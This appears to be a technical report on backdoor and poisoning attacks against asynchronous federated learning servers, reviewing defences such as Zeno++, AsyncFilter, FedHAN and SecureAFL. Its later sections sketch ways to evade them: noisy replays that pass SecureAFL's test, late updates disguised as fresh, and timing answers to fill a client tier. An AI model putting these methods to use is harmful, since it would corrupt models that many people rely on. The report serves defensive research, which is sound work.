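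The simple model doesn't predict this, because it assumes that honest training removes every backdoor at the same rate. *STAIN-FL* attributes the difference to gradual injection, which apparently makes a backdoor harder to dilute. Continuous poisoning creates a stronger backdoor that fades quickly. An attacker that can deliver updates only occasionally may therefore have a lower success rate during the attack but retain some of that success for longer.

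### What experiments show about delay

Before presenting their own attack, Pang and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker controls slow clients. They trained a classifier on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, with 60 clients over 150 rounds. From round 100, the slowest 20 percent of clients either trained on false labels or reversed their updates. Both attacks did more damage on a semi-asynchronous server than on an asynchronous one, although both servers accounted for staleness.

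The researchers attribute this to slow clients taking part more often in a given number of semi-asynchronous rounds than in the same number of asynchronous ones. In their main experiments, clients needed between one and six units of time per update, spread evenly, and the server aggregated once per unit. If the same speeds applied here, the 12 slowest clients would send about 8 percent of all updates. In the last 50 rounds, the semi-asynchronous server would receive about 1,225 updates, around 100 of them malicious. The asynchronous server would receive 50 updates in 50 rounds, about four of them malicious.

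Much of the difference could therefore come from comparing the servers after equal numbers of rounds rather than equal amounts of time. The experiment shows that slow malicious clients can cause harm when the server accepts late updates, but not how much their slowness reduces that harm, because it did not compare them with the same number of fast attackers.

Slow clients could lose much of their influence when servers give stale updates less weight. Pang and colleagues describe weights inversely proportional to staleness as the usual choice for semi-asynchronous servers. Under that rule, a client that takes six times as long as the fastest client would upload one sixth as often and have one sixth of the weight each time, so it would have one thirty-sixth of the influence. By this calculation, the slowest fifth of clients would hold only about 2.4 percent of the total weight.

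The paper's main attack assumes hardware fast enough to avoid this loss, and it did more damage than existing attacks in almost every test. Pang and colleagues attribute the existing attacks' weak results partly to malicious clients being too slow to take part in every round.

Zhuang and colleagues provide indirect evidence about how well an attack works when it relies on preparation from an earlier round. Finding the layers to poison takes a lot of computing, so they tested the effect of doing it less often. On CIFAR-10 with plain averaging, the attack's average success rate fell from about 95 percent when the attacker chose the layers again each round to 37.9 percent when the attacker kept the first round's choice throughout.

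This shows that preparation can lose value as the model changes. But only the choice of layers was old, because the attacker still trained a new poisoned update every time. The test resembles an attack in which the client prepares slowly but trains promptly at each turn, so it doesn't measure the effect of a deferred upload. It is also an extreme case, since training lasted 200 rounds and the attacker chose the layers at the very beginning, when a model typically changes fastest. Late in training, a choice made 20 rounds earlier would probably lose less value.

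Gao and colleagues come closer to testing staleness itself. In each round of their simulation, the server picked one client and gave it a global model drawn at random from the recent past. The model was at most ten versions old, and about five on average. A fifth of the clients were malicious. On a server without defences, an enlarged backdoor update reached a 100 percent success rate on CIFAR-10, although the model's error on ordinary images rose from 22 to 85 percent. On Tiny-ImageNet, a larger set of photographs, the success rate was again 100 percent, but the error rose only from 61 to 62 percent.

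Moderate staleness evidently doesn't make a persistent backdoor harmless. But five versions on that server represent only five updates, while five rounds on the hypothetical synchronous server represent 250, so a value of τ from one kind of server can't be applied directly to another.

Gao and colleagues also raised the maximum delay from 5 to 50. Under a random-noise attack, the error of an older defence called Kardam rose sharply beyond a delay of 20, and eventually the model did little better than guessing. The delay increased for honest clients as well as malicious ones, so Kardam may have failed because honest updates had become harder to recognise. Similarly, when Pang and colleagues raised their system's staleness limit from 3 to 6 and then 9, their attack did more damage each time. The attack's own updates remained fresh, but honest updates differed more, which gave the attacker a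 wider range to work within.

In the "delayed backdoor attack" described in *Poison Egg*, the poisoned update arrives on time but the backdoor appears one round later. Tsutsui and colleagues designed it to defeat servers that undo the latest round when accuracy suddenly drops. By the time the damage appears, the previous model already contains the backdoor, so going back one round doesn't remove it. They tested this on CIFAR-10 after 1,000 rounds of training, and the server's checks failed to remove the backdoor.

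In the same work's tests, an ordinary backdoor became less effective one round after the attack and then recovered without further poisoning. Tsutsui and colleagues cite earlier research in which such a recovery took more than ten rounds. A low success rate just after a late upload therefore does not prove that the upload failed.

No published experiment appears to vary the staleness of malicious updates while keeping everything else the same. A fairly simple test would be to save one poisoned update, add it to the global model after 0, 2 and 20 further rounds in separate runs, and measure the backdoor's success each time. Repeating the test early in training and near convergence would show how much the results depend on how fast the global model is changing.

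### What a server gains by refusing old versions

A synchronous server can use its own records to refuse any update from an earlier round. In the 300-second attack, this blocks delivery at 320 seconds, when the update would be two versions old. The attacker then has to wait until the server selects one of the attacker's clients again.

If the attacker controls one client, the average staleness rises from 2 to 21, and the attacker can deliver only when that client has a turn. With ten clients it rises to 3.5, and with 100 it stays at about 2. Refusing old versions is therefore a real obstacle for an attacker with few clients but hardly affects one with many. After the wait, the poisoned update counts as fresh and has full weight. An attacker that prefers full weight to early delivery could also wait in this way when a server discounts late updates.

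The server also benefits because honest updates become easier to compare. Gao and colleagues point out that most filters were designed for updates that all start from the same global model. Pang and colleagues plotted the updates from a single round without an attack and found them much more spread out on a semi-asynchronous server than on a synchronous one. Filters that can handle this variation are a separate kind of defence.

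On a synchronous server, a deferred update has to blend in with honest updates that all start from the current model. If the update is 21 rounds old and training is still progressing quickly, it may point in a direction that honest updates no longer take, and a filter might flag it. Near convergence, the old and current models are so similar that this difference largely disappears.

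## Defences for servers that accept late updates

A server that accepts late updates can't rely on a deadline to keep slow attackers out, so it has to judge each update by its contents. Most filters look for updates that differ too much from the rest, but honest late updates also differ because they start from older models. A filter strict enough to catch poisoned updates may therefore reject slow honest clients too, and loosening it to accept them may let poisoned updates through.

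### Why honest late updates look suspicious

Kang and Li (2024), in *AsyncFilter*, trained a digit classifier with 500 clients, most of them fast and a few very slow. Their semi-asynchronous server produced a new model after every 150 updates. When they plotted the updates in two dimensions, each level of staleness formed a cluster with its own centre. Differences between the clients' data determined how widely the updates scattered around these centres. Even when all clients had similar data, updates from different model versions differed more from each other than poisoned updates did from honest ones.

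An invented example shows why this is a problem for filters. Suppose each honest update lies 1 away from the centre of equally stale updates, and the centre of updates ten versions old lies 2 away from the centre of fresh ones. An attacker shifts a fresh update by 1.5. If all these displacements are at right angles to each other, Pythagoras' theorem gives the following distances.

| Update | Distance from the centre of fresh updates | Distance from the centre for its own staleness |
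|---|---|---|
| Honest, fresh | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Poisoned, fresh | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Honest, ten versions old | 2.2 | 1.0 |

The centre from which a server measures updates can matter more than how strict its limit is. If the server measures every update from the centre of fresh ones, any limit that excludes the poisoned update also excludes the honest late one. If it instead measures each update from the centre of equally stale updates, a limit of 1.4 excludes the poisoned update and accepts the honest one.

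A fully asynchronous server receives updates one at a time, so it has no batch to compare each one with. Comparing successive updates is risky because they could all come from the same malicious client, as Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) point out in *Zeno++*. Kardam, an early defence for asynchronous servers, rules this out by assuming that if there are q malicious clients, any 2q + 1 consecutive updates include at least q + 1 honest ones.

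Xie and colleagues tested Kardam without enforcing that condition. Kardam discarded every malicious update, but also nearly 99 percent of the honest ones. The resulting model was worse than one trained only on a small dataset held by the server.

### Comparing an update with the server's own data

Zeno++ uses such a dataset to check updates. The server computes its own training step v on clean examples. When a client's step g arrives, the server rescales it to the length of v and accepts it if

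γ × (v · g) − ρ × |g|² ≥ −γ × ε

Here γ is the learning rate, and v · g is the inner product, which is positive when the two steps point in broadly the same direction. The term with ρ penalises large steps, and ε sets how much the server tolerates. Because g and v have the same length after rescaling, the rule simplifies to

cosine similarity of g and v ≥ ρ/γ − ε/|v|²

With the settings in the paper's experiments, the right-hand side is 0.02 − 0.1/|v|². If v has length 1, the server accepts any step with a similarity of at least −0.08, so it rejects only steps that point somewhat backwards. Near convergence, v becomes so short that the rule accepts every step, but the rescaling then makes those steps very short too.

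In the experiments, ten clients trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 photographs, and the server held 2,500 of the 50,000 training images. Updates were up to 15 versions old. When four of the ten clients reversed their steps and enlarged them tenfold, the model learned only slightly more slowly than without an attack. The model still made reasonable progress with eight malicious clients, a majority that would defeat a defence based on comparing clients with one another. However, Zeno++ also rejected about half the honest updates. Steps computed from small batches are noisy, so many honest ones probably had a similarity to v close to zero.

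AFLGuard, a defence from 2022, also computes a reference update from clean data. According to Kang and Li, it accepts a client's update only if its direction and length are both close enough to those of the reference.

Zeno++ and AFLGuard both need data that resemble the clients' data. Gao and colleagues found that both defences became vulnerable even to fairly simple attacks when clients held very different mixes of labels. They also tested a model that predicts steering angles from driving images, with ten clients each representing a car company. Three of the four attacks caused training with Zeno++ to fail completely.

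Many servers, including the one in this report's threat model, have no suitable data. Xie and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party could supply the data, or that trusted clients could upload examples with added noise. Kang and Li object that collecting such data can infringe on clients' privacy.

### Taking the median of several buffers

Yang and Li (2020), in *Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning*, designed a method called BASGD for servers without data. ("Byzantine" clients are ones that may behave arbitrarily, through malice or malfunction.) The server divides the clients among B buffers. When an update arrives, the server adds it to a running average in that client's buffer:

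new average = ((n − 1) × old average + new update) ÷ n

where n counts the updates in the buffer, including the new one. Once every buffer holds at least one update, the server takes the median of the B averages separately for each parameter, or a trimmed mean. It changes the model accordingly and empties the buffers. If some buffers stay empty for too long, the server clears them all and reassigns the clients.

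A client that sends ten updates before the next model change still affects only one buffer. Yang and Li argue that a server without data needs a limit like this, because malicious clients could otherwise overwhelm it by reporting much more often than others. The median withstands malicious clients as long as they affect fewer than half the buffers. If ten of 50 clients are malicious, the server needs at least 21 buffers, with two or three clients in each, to guarantee this.

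However, each buffer mixes updates of different ages, so BASGD does not distinguish the effects of lateness from those of poisoning. The server also averages each buffer before taking the median across buffers, so one very large update can spoil every honest contribution in its buffer. This may be why BASGD did badly in a test by Gao and colleagues in which a fifth of the clients sent large random noise. The model misclassified 81 percent of CIFAR-10 images with BASGD and 80 percent without any defence.

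Catalyst, the method in *Asynchronous Byzantine Federated Learning*, also needs no data on the server. It adapts the clustering steps of FLAME, a filter for synchronous servers, to updates that arrive at different times.

### Sorting updates by staleness

In *Sageflow* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2021), the server produces a new model at fixed intervals and includes late updates in a later round instead of discarding them. It groups updates that started from the same model version and, within each group, tests the clients' trained models on a small public dataset in two ways.

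It first measures entropy, or how undecided a model's predictions are. If the model gives class q a probability p_q, the entropy for one example is

−(p_1 log p_1 + p_2 log p_2 + …)

With ten classes, this ranges from 0 for complete certainty to about 2.3 for a uniform guess. The server discards any model whose average entropy exceeds a threshold. It then weights the remaining models by

number of training examples ÷ (loss on the public data)^δ

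where loss is the usual measure of prediction error. With δ = 1, a model with ten times the loss gets a tenth of the weight. Finally, the server combines the groups, giving older ones less weight.

The two tests detect different attacks. In one experiment, malicious clients reversed the sign of every model parameter and shrank it to a tenth of its size. The resulting models' predictions were almost random, so their entropy was high. Models trained on false labels made confident but wrong predictions, so their loss was high.

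In these experiments, the server picked 20 of 100 clients per round, four of them malicious. Each result arrived on time, one round late or two rounds late, with equal probability. The table shows the model's accuracy when malicious clients sent the reversed and shrunken models. RFA is a robust aggregation rule based on the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the models.

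| Server's approach | MNIST digits | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits for every client, uses RFA | 96.2% | 70.0% | 17.2% |
| Ignores late clients, uses RFA | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Groups by staleness, uses RFA in each group | 95.8% | 73.6% | 10.0% |
| Sageflow | 97.3% | 85.2% | 63.8% |

The second row is direct evidence against relying on a deadline, because 10 percent accuracy is no better than guessing among ten classes. Park and colleagues explain that the malicious share of a round could rise far above 20 percent when the server ignored late clients. On average, fewer than seven of the 20 clients answered on time, and by a rough calculation malicious clients outnumbered honest ones about once in 80 rounds. This could happen even if the malicious clients were no faster than the honest ones, and a single such round could undo much of the training.

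The third row shows that grouping alone isn't enough either, because a small group can also have a malicious majority. Sageflow does better by testing each model on public data, but it too depends on clean data, in this case 2 percent of the training set.

### AsyncFilter

Kang and Li also group updates by staleness, but their filter needs no data on the server. In their main experiments, the server waits until 40 of 100 clients have reported and excludes updates that are 20 or more versions old. It then takes the following steps:

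1. It sorts the updates by staleness and keeps a moving average for each group, which also covers earlier rounds.
2. It measures each update's distance from the average for its group.
3. It turns these distances into suspicion scores between 0 and 1.
4. It divides the scores into three clusters with k-means, a standard method that groups similar numbers.
5. It rejects the cluster with the highest scores and accepts the one with the lowest. Updates in the middle cluster can contribute later.

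The middle cluster is meant to protect honest clients with unusual data. When Kang and Li used only two clusters, the filter rejected too many honest updates, and the model was less accurate under all four attacks they tried. But k-means always produces a highest-scoring cluster, so the filter rejects some updates even when every client is honest.

The experiments used four image datasets and delays that made most clients fast and a few very slow. Each client held examples mainly from a few classes. CINIC-10, an extended version of CIFAR-10, gave the clearest results. The table shows the model's accuracy under four attacks designed to reduce its overall accuracy. GD (gradient deviation) pushes the model in the opposite direction to honest training, and LIE (Little Is Enough) makes small changes to the average honest update. MinMax and MinSum keep malicious updates within the normal spread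 of honest ones.

| Attack on CINIC-10 | No filter, 20% malicious | AsyncFilter, 20% malicious | No filter, 40% malicious | AsyncFilter, 40% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GD | 10.0% | 49.2% | 10.0% | 38.1% |
| LIE | 26.3% | 53.2% | 10.0% | 34.5% |
| MinMax | 17.3% | 56.8% | 10.0% | 46.9% |
| MinSum | 51.3% | 52.3% | 51.7% | 46.9% |

Without an attack, accuracy was 56.0 percent with no filter and 53.4 percent with AsyncFilter. AsyncFilter's accuracy was higher under MinMax, at 56.8 percent, than without an attack, so differences of about three points may be chance. The large gains are more convincing. Where an attack did little damage, the filter sometimes lowered accuracy, as in the last row with 40 percent malicious clients. Under LIE on FashionMNIST, it reduced accuracy from 86.2 to 83.1 percent.

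FLDetector, which predicts each client's next update, did worse in most of these tests. On MNIST, it reduced accuracy under every attack. Kang and Li's explanation is that it ignores staleness. They did not test backdoors or compare AsyncFilter with Zeno++, AFLGuard, BASGD or Sageflow.

Small groups could be a weakness here too, because 40 updates spread over as many as 20 levels of staleness can leave an average of as few as two per level. The moving average helps by including earlier rounds, but if most clients with a given delay are malicious, their updates will dominate the average for that level.

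### FedHAN and its cache of old updates

*FedHAN* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares each update with the step the server took from the same model version. It also lets weak devices train a smaller version of the network. When one of these devices sends an update, the server fills in the missing parameters from that device's earlier updates and caches the completed update.

The server aggregates updates once a set number have arrived. It gives an update that is τ versions old a weight of β^τ. The experiments use β = 0.9, so an update ten versions old counts about a third as much as a fresh one. The server also reuses cached updates from clients that haven't reported, if they point in a similar direction to the new ones.

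To detect attacks, a FedHAN server measures the distance between each client's cached update and the server's own step from the corresponding model version. It then uses DBSCAN, a clustering method, to check whether the distances form distinct groups or include outliers. If they do, the server uses k-means to split the clients into two groups and removes the group with the larger distances. Unlike AsyncFilter, FedHAN can leave all clients in place.

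After finding malicious clients, the server returns to a model from several rounds earlier and trains again without them. To save time, it asks the remaining clients for new updates only at the start and at intervals. In between, it uses their stored updates to estimate what they would have sent, with the same formula FLDetector uses for its predictions.

The detection tests used MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 with 50 clients, ten of them malicious, and the server aggregated after every ten reports. FedHAN classified every client correctly under an attack that distorts model parameters. It classified 91 percent of clients correctly under backdoor attacks on MNIST and 87 percent under backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, but 82 percent under false-label attacks on CIFAR-10.

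The paper's text and table differ on which error rates refer to honest clients. For false labels on CIFAR-10, the two rates are 31 and 14 percent. If the detector missed 31 percent of malicious clients and wrongly flagged 14 percent of honest ones, its accuracy would be 82.6 percent. Swapping the rates would give 72.4 percent. The reported accuracy of 82 percent supports the first reading, in which the detector missed about three of the ten malicious clients and removed five or six of the 40 honest ones.

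In a CIFAR-10 test without attacks, with 1,000 clients and 20 reports per aggregation, the system reached between 43.9 and 47.3 percent accuracy, depending on how much the clients' data and networks differed. The better of two other asynchronous methods reached between 34.5 and 41.4 percent. After the system recovered from a backdoor attack, the backdoor succeeded about 12.7 percent of the time. Recovery worked less well as the share of malicious clients grew. In one MNIST backdoor test where 40 percent of clients were malicious, accuracy fell by 12.8 percent.

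FedHAN can need a large cache because the server stores four sets of numbers per client, each as large as the full model. With 1,000 clients and an 11-million-parameter network, the cache takes up about 176 gigabytes. The server also stores the recent updates it needs for recovery.

### Comparing a client with its own past

SecureAFL, the defence that Gao and colleagues published in 2026, checks how sharply a client's updates change. When a new update arrives, the server compares it with the client's previous one and calculates

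λ = |new update − previous update| ÷ |model behind the new update − model behind the previous update|

An honest client's update should change only gradually as the model changes, so a high λ is suspicious. The server accepts the update if λ is no higher than the 80th percentile of all the values it has recorded. If the values stay broadly similar over time, about one in five updates will fail the test even without an attack.

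The server then uses the same formula as FedHAN's recovery to estimate what every other client would have sent if it had trained on the current model. It takes the median of these estimates and the new update, parameter by parameter, and applies the result to the model. If the new update failed the test, the server uses only the estimates. With 50 clients, a poisoned update that passes the test is only one of the 50 values in each median.

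The estimates are rough. In a FashionMNIST test, their average error was 81 percent of the true updates' length between rounds 200 and 300, and still 59 percent late in training. Even so, they greatly improved the defence against an attack with enlarged backdoor updates. With the full defence, the model misclassified 18 percent of FashionMNIST images and the backdoor succeeded 7 percent of the time. Without the estimates, the misclassification rate was 72 percent and the backdoor's success rate was 90 percent. Without the λ test, the rates were 34 and 41 percent.

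When Gao and colleagues made the λ test stricter by lowering its limit from the 80th to the 40th percentile, the error under an attack designed to exploit SecureAFL rose from 18 to 23 percent. The stricter limit probably excluded more of the useful updates from honest clients.

They compared SecureAFL with six other methods on five datasets, in the simulation described earlier, where a fifth of the clients were malicious. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 with 50 clients. In cells with two figures, the first is the model's error on ordinary images and the second is the backdoor's success rate. The last column gives results under the attack designed to exploit SecureAFL.

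| Defence | No attack | Random noise | Enlarged backdoor | Neurotoxin | Designed attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 80% | 85% / 100% | 56% / 88% | 86% |
| Kardam | 25% | 45% | 56% / 42% | 71% / 71% | 87% |
| BASGD | 29% | 81% | 87% / 97% | 70% / 56% | 89% |
| Sageflow | 28% | 83% | 89% / 100% | 79% / 92% | 81% |
| Zeno++ | 23% | 33% | 63% / 54% | 43% / 37% | 32% |
| AFLGuard | 25% | 37% | 44% / 26% | 45% / 32% | 37% |
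| SecureAFL | 23% | 30% | 29% / 3% | 26% / 7% | 35% |

SecureAFL did best against the backdoors by a wide margin, although Zeno++ did slightly better against the designed attack. On FashionMNIST, SecureAFL still had the lowest error of the methods compared when 40 percent of clients were malicious. It also remained stable when the maximum delay rose to 50 versions.

The comparison may be unfair to Sageflow, which works on batches of updates, because Gao and colleagues classify it as a method that handles one update at a time. If they ran it that way, every group contained a single model, so weighting models by their loss had no effect within a group. The server also had only 100 clean examples for the three defences that need them, compared with 2,500 in the original Zeno++ experiments and about 1,000 in Sageflow's.

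SecureAFL's estimates take computing time as well as storage. They took 0.06 seconds with 50 clients and a network of one million parameters. If that time grew in proportion to both the number of clients and the number of parameters, 1,000 clients and 11 million parameters would take about 13 seconds. The hypothetical asynchronous server, with 50 clients training at once and 80 seconds per update, receives an update every 1.6 seconds, so it would need much faster hardware or fewer estimates to keep up.

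### What each defence requires

The table compares what each defence requires and the conditions under which researchers tested it. For AFLGuard and BASGD, the conditions come from the experiments by Gao and colleagues.

| Defence | Clean data on the server | Record of each client | Malicious share tested | Simulated delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeno++ | Yes | No | 40% and 80% | Random, up to 15 versions |
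| AFLGuard | Yes | No | 10–40% | Random, up to 50 versions |
| BASGD | No | Buffer assignment | 10–40% | Random, up to 50 versions |
| Sageflow | Yes | No | 10–20% in the main tests | 0 to 2 rounds |
| AsyncFilter | No | No | 20% and 40% | Mostly fast clients, a few slow |
| FedHAN | No | Past updates | 20% for detection, up to 40% for recovery | Depend on who reports first |
| SecureAFL | No | Past updates | 10–40% | Random, up to 50 versions |

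Among the defences that need no clean data, AsyncFilter is the easiest to use with large numbers of phones. FedHAN and SecureAFL need a client's earlier updates, so they are much better suited to organisations that take part regularly.

All seven defences have to examine individual updates or trained models, so none works in its published form with secure aggregation. Park and colleagues leave the problem of combining defences with secure aggregation to future work.

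### How the defences handle slow attackers

An attacker with fast hardware can send poisoned updates with little or no staleness. The experiments partly cover this case, since some of their malicious updates were fresh. But they mostly drew malicious and honest clients' delays from the same distribution, whereas a faster client can also send updates more often. Suppose five of the 50 clients on the hypothetical asynchronous server are malicious and work three times as fast as the others. They send 15 updates while the other 45 clients send one each, so their share of the updates rises from 10 to 25 percent.

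BASGD, FedHAN and SecureAFL should limit this advantage, because a client that reports three times as often still has only one buffer, one cache entry or one value in the median. AsyncFilter has no such limit, although 25 percent is within the range that Kang and Li tested. None of the experiments included the attack by Pang and colleagues, which assumes fast hardware and produces updates within the range of honest ones. Gao and colleagues mention the work by Pang and colleagues but list it as a defence.

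No experiment tested replayed updates, so we can only infer how the defences would handle them. SecureAFL's λ test would accept an exact replay of a client's previous update, because the difference between the two is zero and the test has no lower limit. If the attacker adds noise half as long as the update, the difference is 0.5 times the update's length. If an honest client's successive updates have equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.3, they differ by √(2 − 2 × 0.3), or 1.18 times their length. The noisy replay would therefore differ less from the previous update than the honest update would. A lower limit on λ might catch such replays, but it would need testing near convergence, when honest updates could also change little.

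An attacker may not need to send a placeholder to a server that uses SecureAFL or FedHAN. When a client is silent, SecureAFL estimates its next update from the last one it sent, and FedHAN may reuse the last update. One poisoned update that gets through can therefore keep influencing the model while the client does nothing. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that estimates for malicious clients are still harmful, which is one reason they take the median.

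Zeno++ and AFLGuard would probably accept an old honest update that still points in a useful direction, which would do little harm. They would treat a replayed poisoned update much like the original, unless the reference step had changed. BASGD confines repeated copies from one client to that client's buffer, where they outweigh the updates from honest clients that share it.

No experiment tested a deferred upload either. With AsyncFilter, presenting an old poisoned update as fresh could make it easier to detect. In the earlier distance example, a poisoned update ten versions old lies 1.8 from the centre for its own staleness. If the attacker presents it as fresh, the server compares it with fresh updates, and the distance rises to √(1² + 1.5² + 2²), or 2.7. Near convergence, the centres move closer together and the server loses this advantage.

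The attacker gains more from disguising a late update as fresh when the server uses FedHAN. An update reported as 21 versions late has a weight of 0.9²¹, or about 0.11, while one that appears fresh has a weight of 1. With SecureAFL, the server would divide by the distance to a newer model than the one the attacker used. That distance is usually larger, so λ would be too low. BASGD and Zeno++ do not use an update's stated age to evaluate it, so the attacker would gain nothing by disguising its age.

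## Rules for dropping and readmitting clients, and what they cost honest slow devices

The filters described so far assess updates after they arrive. A server also has rules for which clients to select, how many late answers to tolerate and when to let a client return. An attacker sends placeholders mainly to satisfy these rules. The rules also affect honest people whose phones are too slow to meet them.

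Suppose the server in this example also has an honest but slow phone as a client. The phone trains for 130 seconds and uploads for 20, so its update arrives after 150 seconds, 30 seconds past the deadline.

### Selecting clients by speed

A server that selects clients at random spends much of its time waiting for slow ones. Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Oort*, proposed choosing clients by a score instead:

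score = number of examples × typical loss × speed factor

A high loss suggests that the model still has a lot to learn from the client's data. The speed factor is 1 for any client that finishes within a target time T. For a client that takes a longer time t, the factor is (T/t)² under the paper's standard setting.

If T is 120 seconds, the slow phone has a speed factor of (120/150)² = 0.64, so its data must look 1.56 times as useful to make up for its speed. A client that took 320 seconds to deliver a poisoned update would have a factor of only 0.14. If it sent a placeholder after 80 seconds, its factor would be 1, the same as for a trained update sent on time, because the factor depends only on when a response arrives.

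Each client also calculates its own loss, and Lai and colleagues note that a corrupted client might exaggerate it. Oort therefore caps unusually high scores, picks at random among the high-scoring clients, and stops favouring a client after selecting it more than ten times. In tests where some clients trained on wrong labels, Oort still outperformed random selection, but those clients did not send fake updates to appear on time.

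*TiFL* (Chai, Truex and colleagues, 2020) groups clients by response time. The server first runs several profiling rounds, in which it asks every client to train and waits up to a fixed time limit. It excludes any client that times out in every profiling round and sorts the rest into tiers. It then picks the clients for each training round from a single tier, so that fast clients don't have to wait for slow ones.

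If the maximum were 120 seconds, the slow phone would time out every time and never take part. A slow attacker could avoid exclusion by answering promptly just once, even with a placeholder. Tiers could also group malicious clients together. If the example server had five tiers of 200 clients, 100 malicious clients could time their answers to be placed in the same tier and make up half of it. More than four in ten of that tier's rounds would then have a malicious majority, which no median or trimmed mean can withstand.

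Newer systems still favour fast answers. *Robust Federated Learning Under Real-World Client Churn* (Garg, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents FeLiX, which selects clients by speed and by how much the model could learn from their data. It reached its target accuracy up to 2.37 times as fast as earlier methods. The server marks a client as unavailable if it hasn't responded within 90 seconds of receiving a task. A phone that took 150 seconds to respond would therefore be marked unavailable, while a client that sent a placeholder response after 80 seconds would stay available.

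FeLiX also accepts late updates and gives them more weight if the client reports a high loss, because such an update may still contain something new. With one plausible choice of settings, the weight is

0.5 × (1 + τ)^(−0.5) + 0.5 × (1.5 − 1/(1 + loss))

where the second bracket can't exceed 1. An update 20 versions late has a weight of 0.40 if the client reports a loss of 0.1, and 0.61 if it reports a loss of 1. The loss comes from the client's own message, so a dishonest client could recover some of the weight that it lost by being late.

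Németh, Lozano and colleagues (2022), in *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Client Selection in Federated Learning*, warn that client selection "opens a new vulnerability", because malicious clients can change their behaviour to look more attractive. One method in their survey, FedCS, seems especially easy to abuse because clients estimate their own training time and the server selects only those whose estimate is below a threshold.

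### How much frequent selection helps an attacker

*Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* describes an early experiment in which the server selected malicious clients more often. Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues trained image classifiers with 50 clients, five in each round. From round 75 of 200, malicious clients sent updates trained on false labels, such as dogs labelled as cats. They set the probability of a malicious client filling each place in a round between 60 and 90 percent, to imitate an attacker that keeps its devices plugged in and online while honest phones are in use.

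When at least 10 percent of all clients were malicious, the share of images in the targeted class that the model recognised fell by more than 20 percentage points in some settings. The drop was largest at 90 percent. With fewer malicious clients, the setting made little difference because there were too few to fill the places. At 4 percent, for instance, there were only two for five places.

Tolpegin and colleagues set these probabilities directly and did not simulate a server that rewards punctuality. The probabilities were also very high. With 100 malicious clients among 1,000, a server would have to be 13.5 times as likely to select each malicious client as each honest one to give malicious clients 60 percent of the places. Punctuality alone would usually give a much smaller advantage, and in the earlier calculation it raised the malicious share only from 10 to 12.9 percent.

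### What exclusion costs honest clients

If one honest phone in 20 always needs 150 seconds, a 120-second deadline shuts out 45 of the hypothetical server's 900 honest clients. The malicious share of the remaining clients rises only from 10 to 10.5 percent. Losing those phones' data does more harm, especially if it differs from everyone else's.

Hard and colleagues tested this problem by giving the handwritten digits 0 to 4 only to the 800 slow clients among 3,400, so a server that ignored slow clients would never learn these digits. Existing synchronous methods and the semi-asynchronous FedBuff all struggled to learn from severely delayed clients. Hard and colleagues point out that a phone's memory and connection speed may reflect its owner's income. A speech recogniser trained mostly on fast phones might therefore make more mistakes with some dialects.

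How much accuracy is lost by excluding slow clients depends on whether their data is similar to that of fast clients. When Chai and colleagues gave all clients similar data and selected only the fastest tier, training on CIFAR-10 took about one eleventh of the time, with little loss of accuracy. On the handwriting dataset FEMNIST, where clients' data varied, the same policy reduced accuracy by almost 10 percent compared with random selection. The fastest clients were fast partly because they had fewer examples. A version of TiFL that selected tiers more often when the model performed poorly on them reached 82.1 percent accuracy, against 82.4 percent for random selection, in a seventh of the time.

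A fixed time target can also do more harm as training goes on. Oort normally relaxes its target when the fast clients have little left to contribute. When Lai and colleagues turned this off, final accuracy was 2.4 to 3.1 percent lower.

In *FedStrag*, Kumar and Srirama (2025) trained models on Raspberry Pis, which are small, cheap computers, and varied the pattern of stragglers. Stale updates had a significant effect on the model, but a weighted average designed for them did better than ordinary federated averaging in every case. This supports adapting the average to late updates, although the study didn't measure how much harm dropping them would have done.

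An attacker can also do damage by blocking honest clients' uploads. *DROPFL*, a 2024 paper by Qian, Shen and colleagues, simulated an attacker that could block some clients' uploads but not alter them. When it blocked the clients with the most valuable data, accuracy fell from 47.8 to 44.5 percent in one test with uneven data. Blocking also increased the number of rounds needed to reach 90 percent accuracy on handwritten digits. A deadline could have a similar effect without an attacker if the slow phones hold the most valuable data. A server that removes clients for missing deadlines would make the attack worse, because blocking a single upload could exclude an honest client permanently.

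When the clients are organisations, the harm from dropping one can be hard to notice. In *Analyzing the Impact of Participant Failures in Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, Stricker, Bermbach and Zirpins (2025) simulated groups of four to ten organisations in which one organisation was present for only two of the 20 rounds. Each organisation tested the model on its own data, so the missing one's data dropped out of the test as well as the training. As a result, the model looked better than it was when the organisations' data differed strongly. If a server excludes a slow hospital, the average score may rise while the model gets worse for that hospital's patients.

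Stricker and colleagues also found that a client's taking part in the last two rounds could help the model more than taking part only in early ones, because the model forgets what it learned earlier. This is a reason to readmit a recovered client before training ends, but poisoning also does the most damage in the final rounds.

Some current systems deliberately exclude clients with slow connections. In an evaluation of *DisAgg* (2026), a secure aggregation system, 10 percent of clients had 3G connections. The system treated them as dropouts and raised its dropout tolerance to 20 percent so the server could keep a shorter timeout suited to 4G.

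### Binding uploads to a round and refusing repeats

Researchers have measured how random selection, participation limits and shorter training affect speed and accuracy. The claims below about version binding, refusing repeated updates and probation after absence are inferred from how servers work, and an operator should test them before relying on them.

The server can bind each update to a round by issuing a ticket with each model it sends out. The ticket lists the client, the round and the model version, and the server keeps a copy. The server accepts at most one update per ticket. A synchronous server also cancels the ticket when the round closes.

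This stops a client from submitting an update for an earlier round or giving a false version number for its ticket. But without hardware attestation, it doesn't stop a deferred upload, because the attacker can send the old update values under a new ticket.

Tickets add little overhead, and they can help honest stragglers. Hard and colleagues developed two algorithms that assign late updates to their original round. One of them, FARe-DUST, updates the global model from the clients that respond first and adds each late update to a stored total for its round. It then applies one of these totals to the latest model to create a "teacher", and clients in later rounds train partly to match the teacher's predictions. The slow phone could contribute this way without delaying anyone. A late poisoned update could also influence the teacher, so the server would still need a filter.

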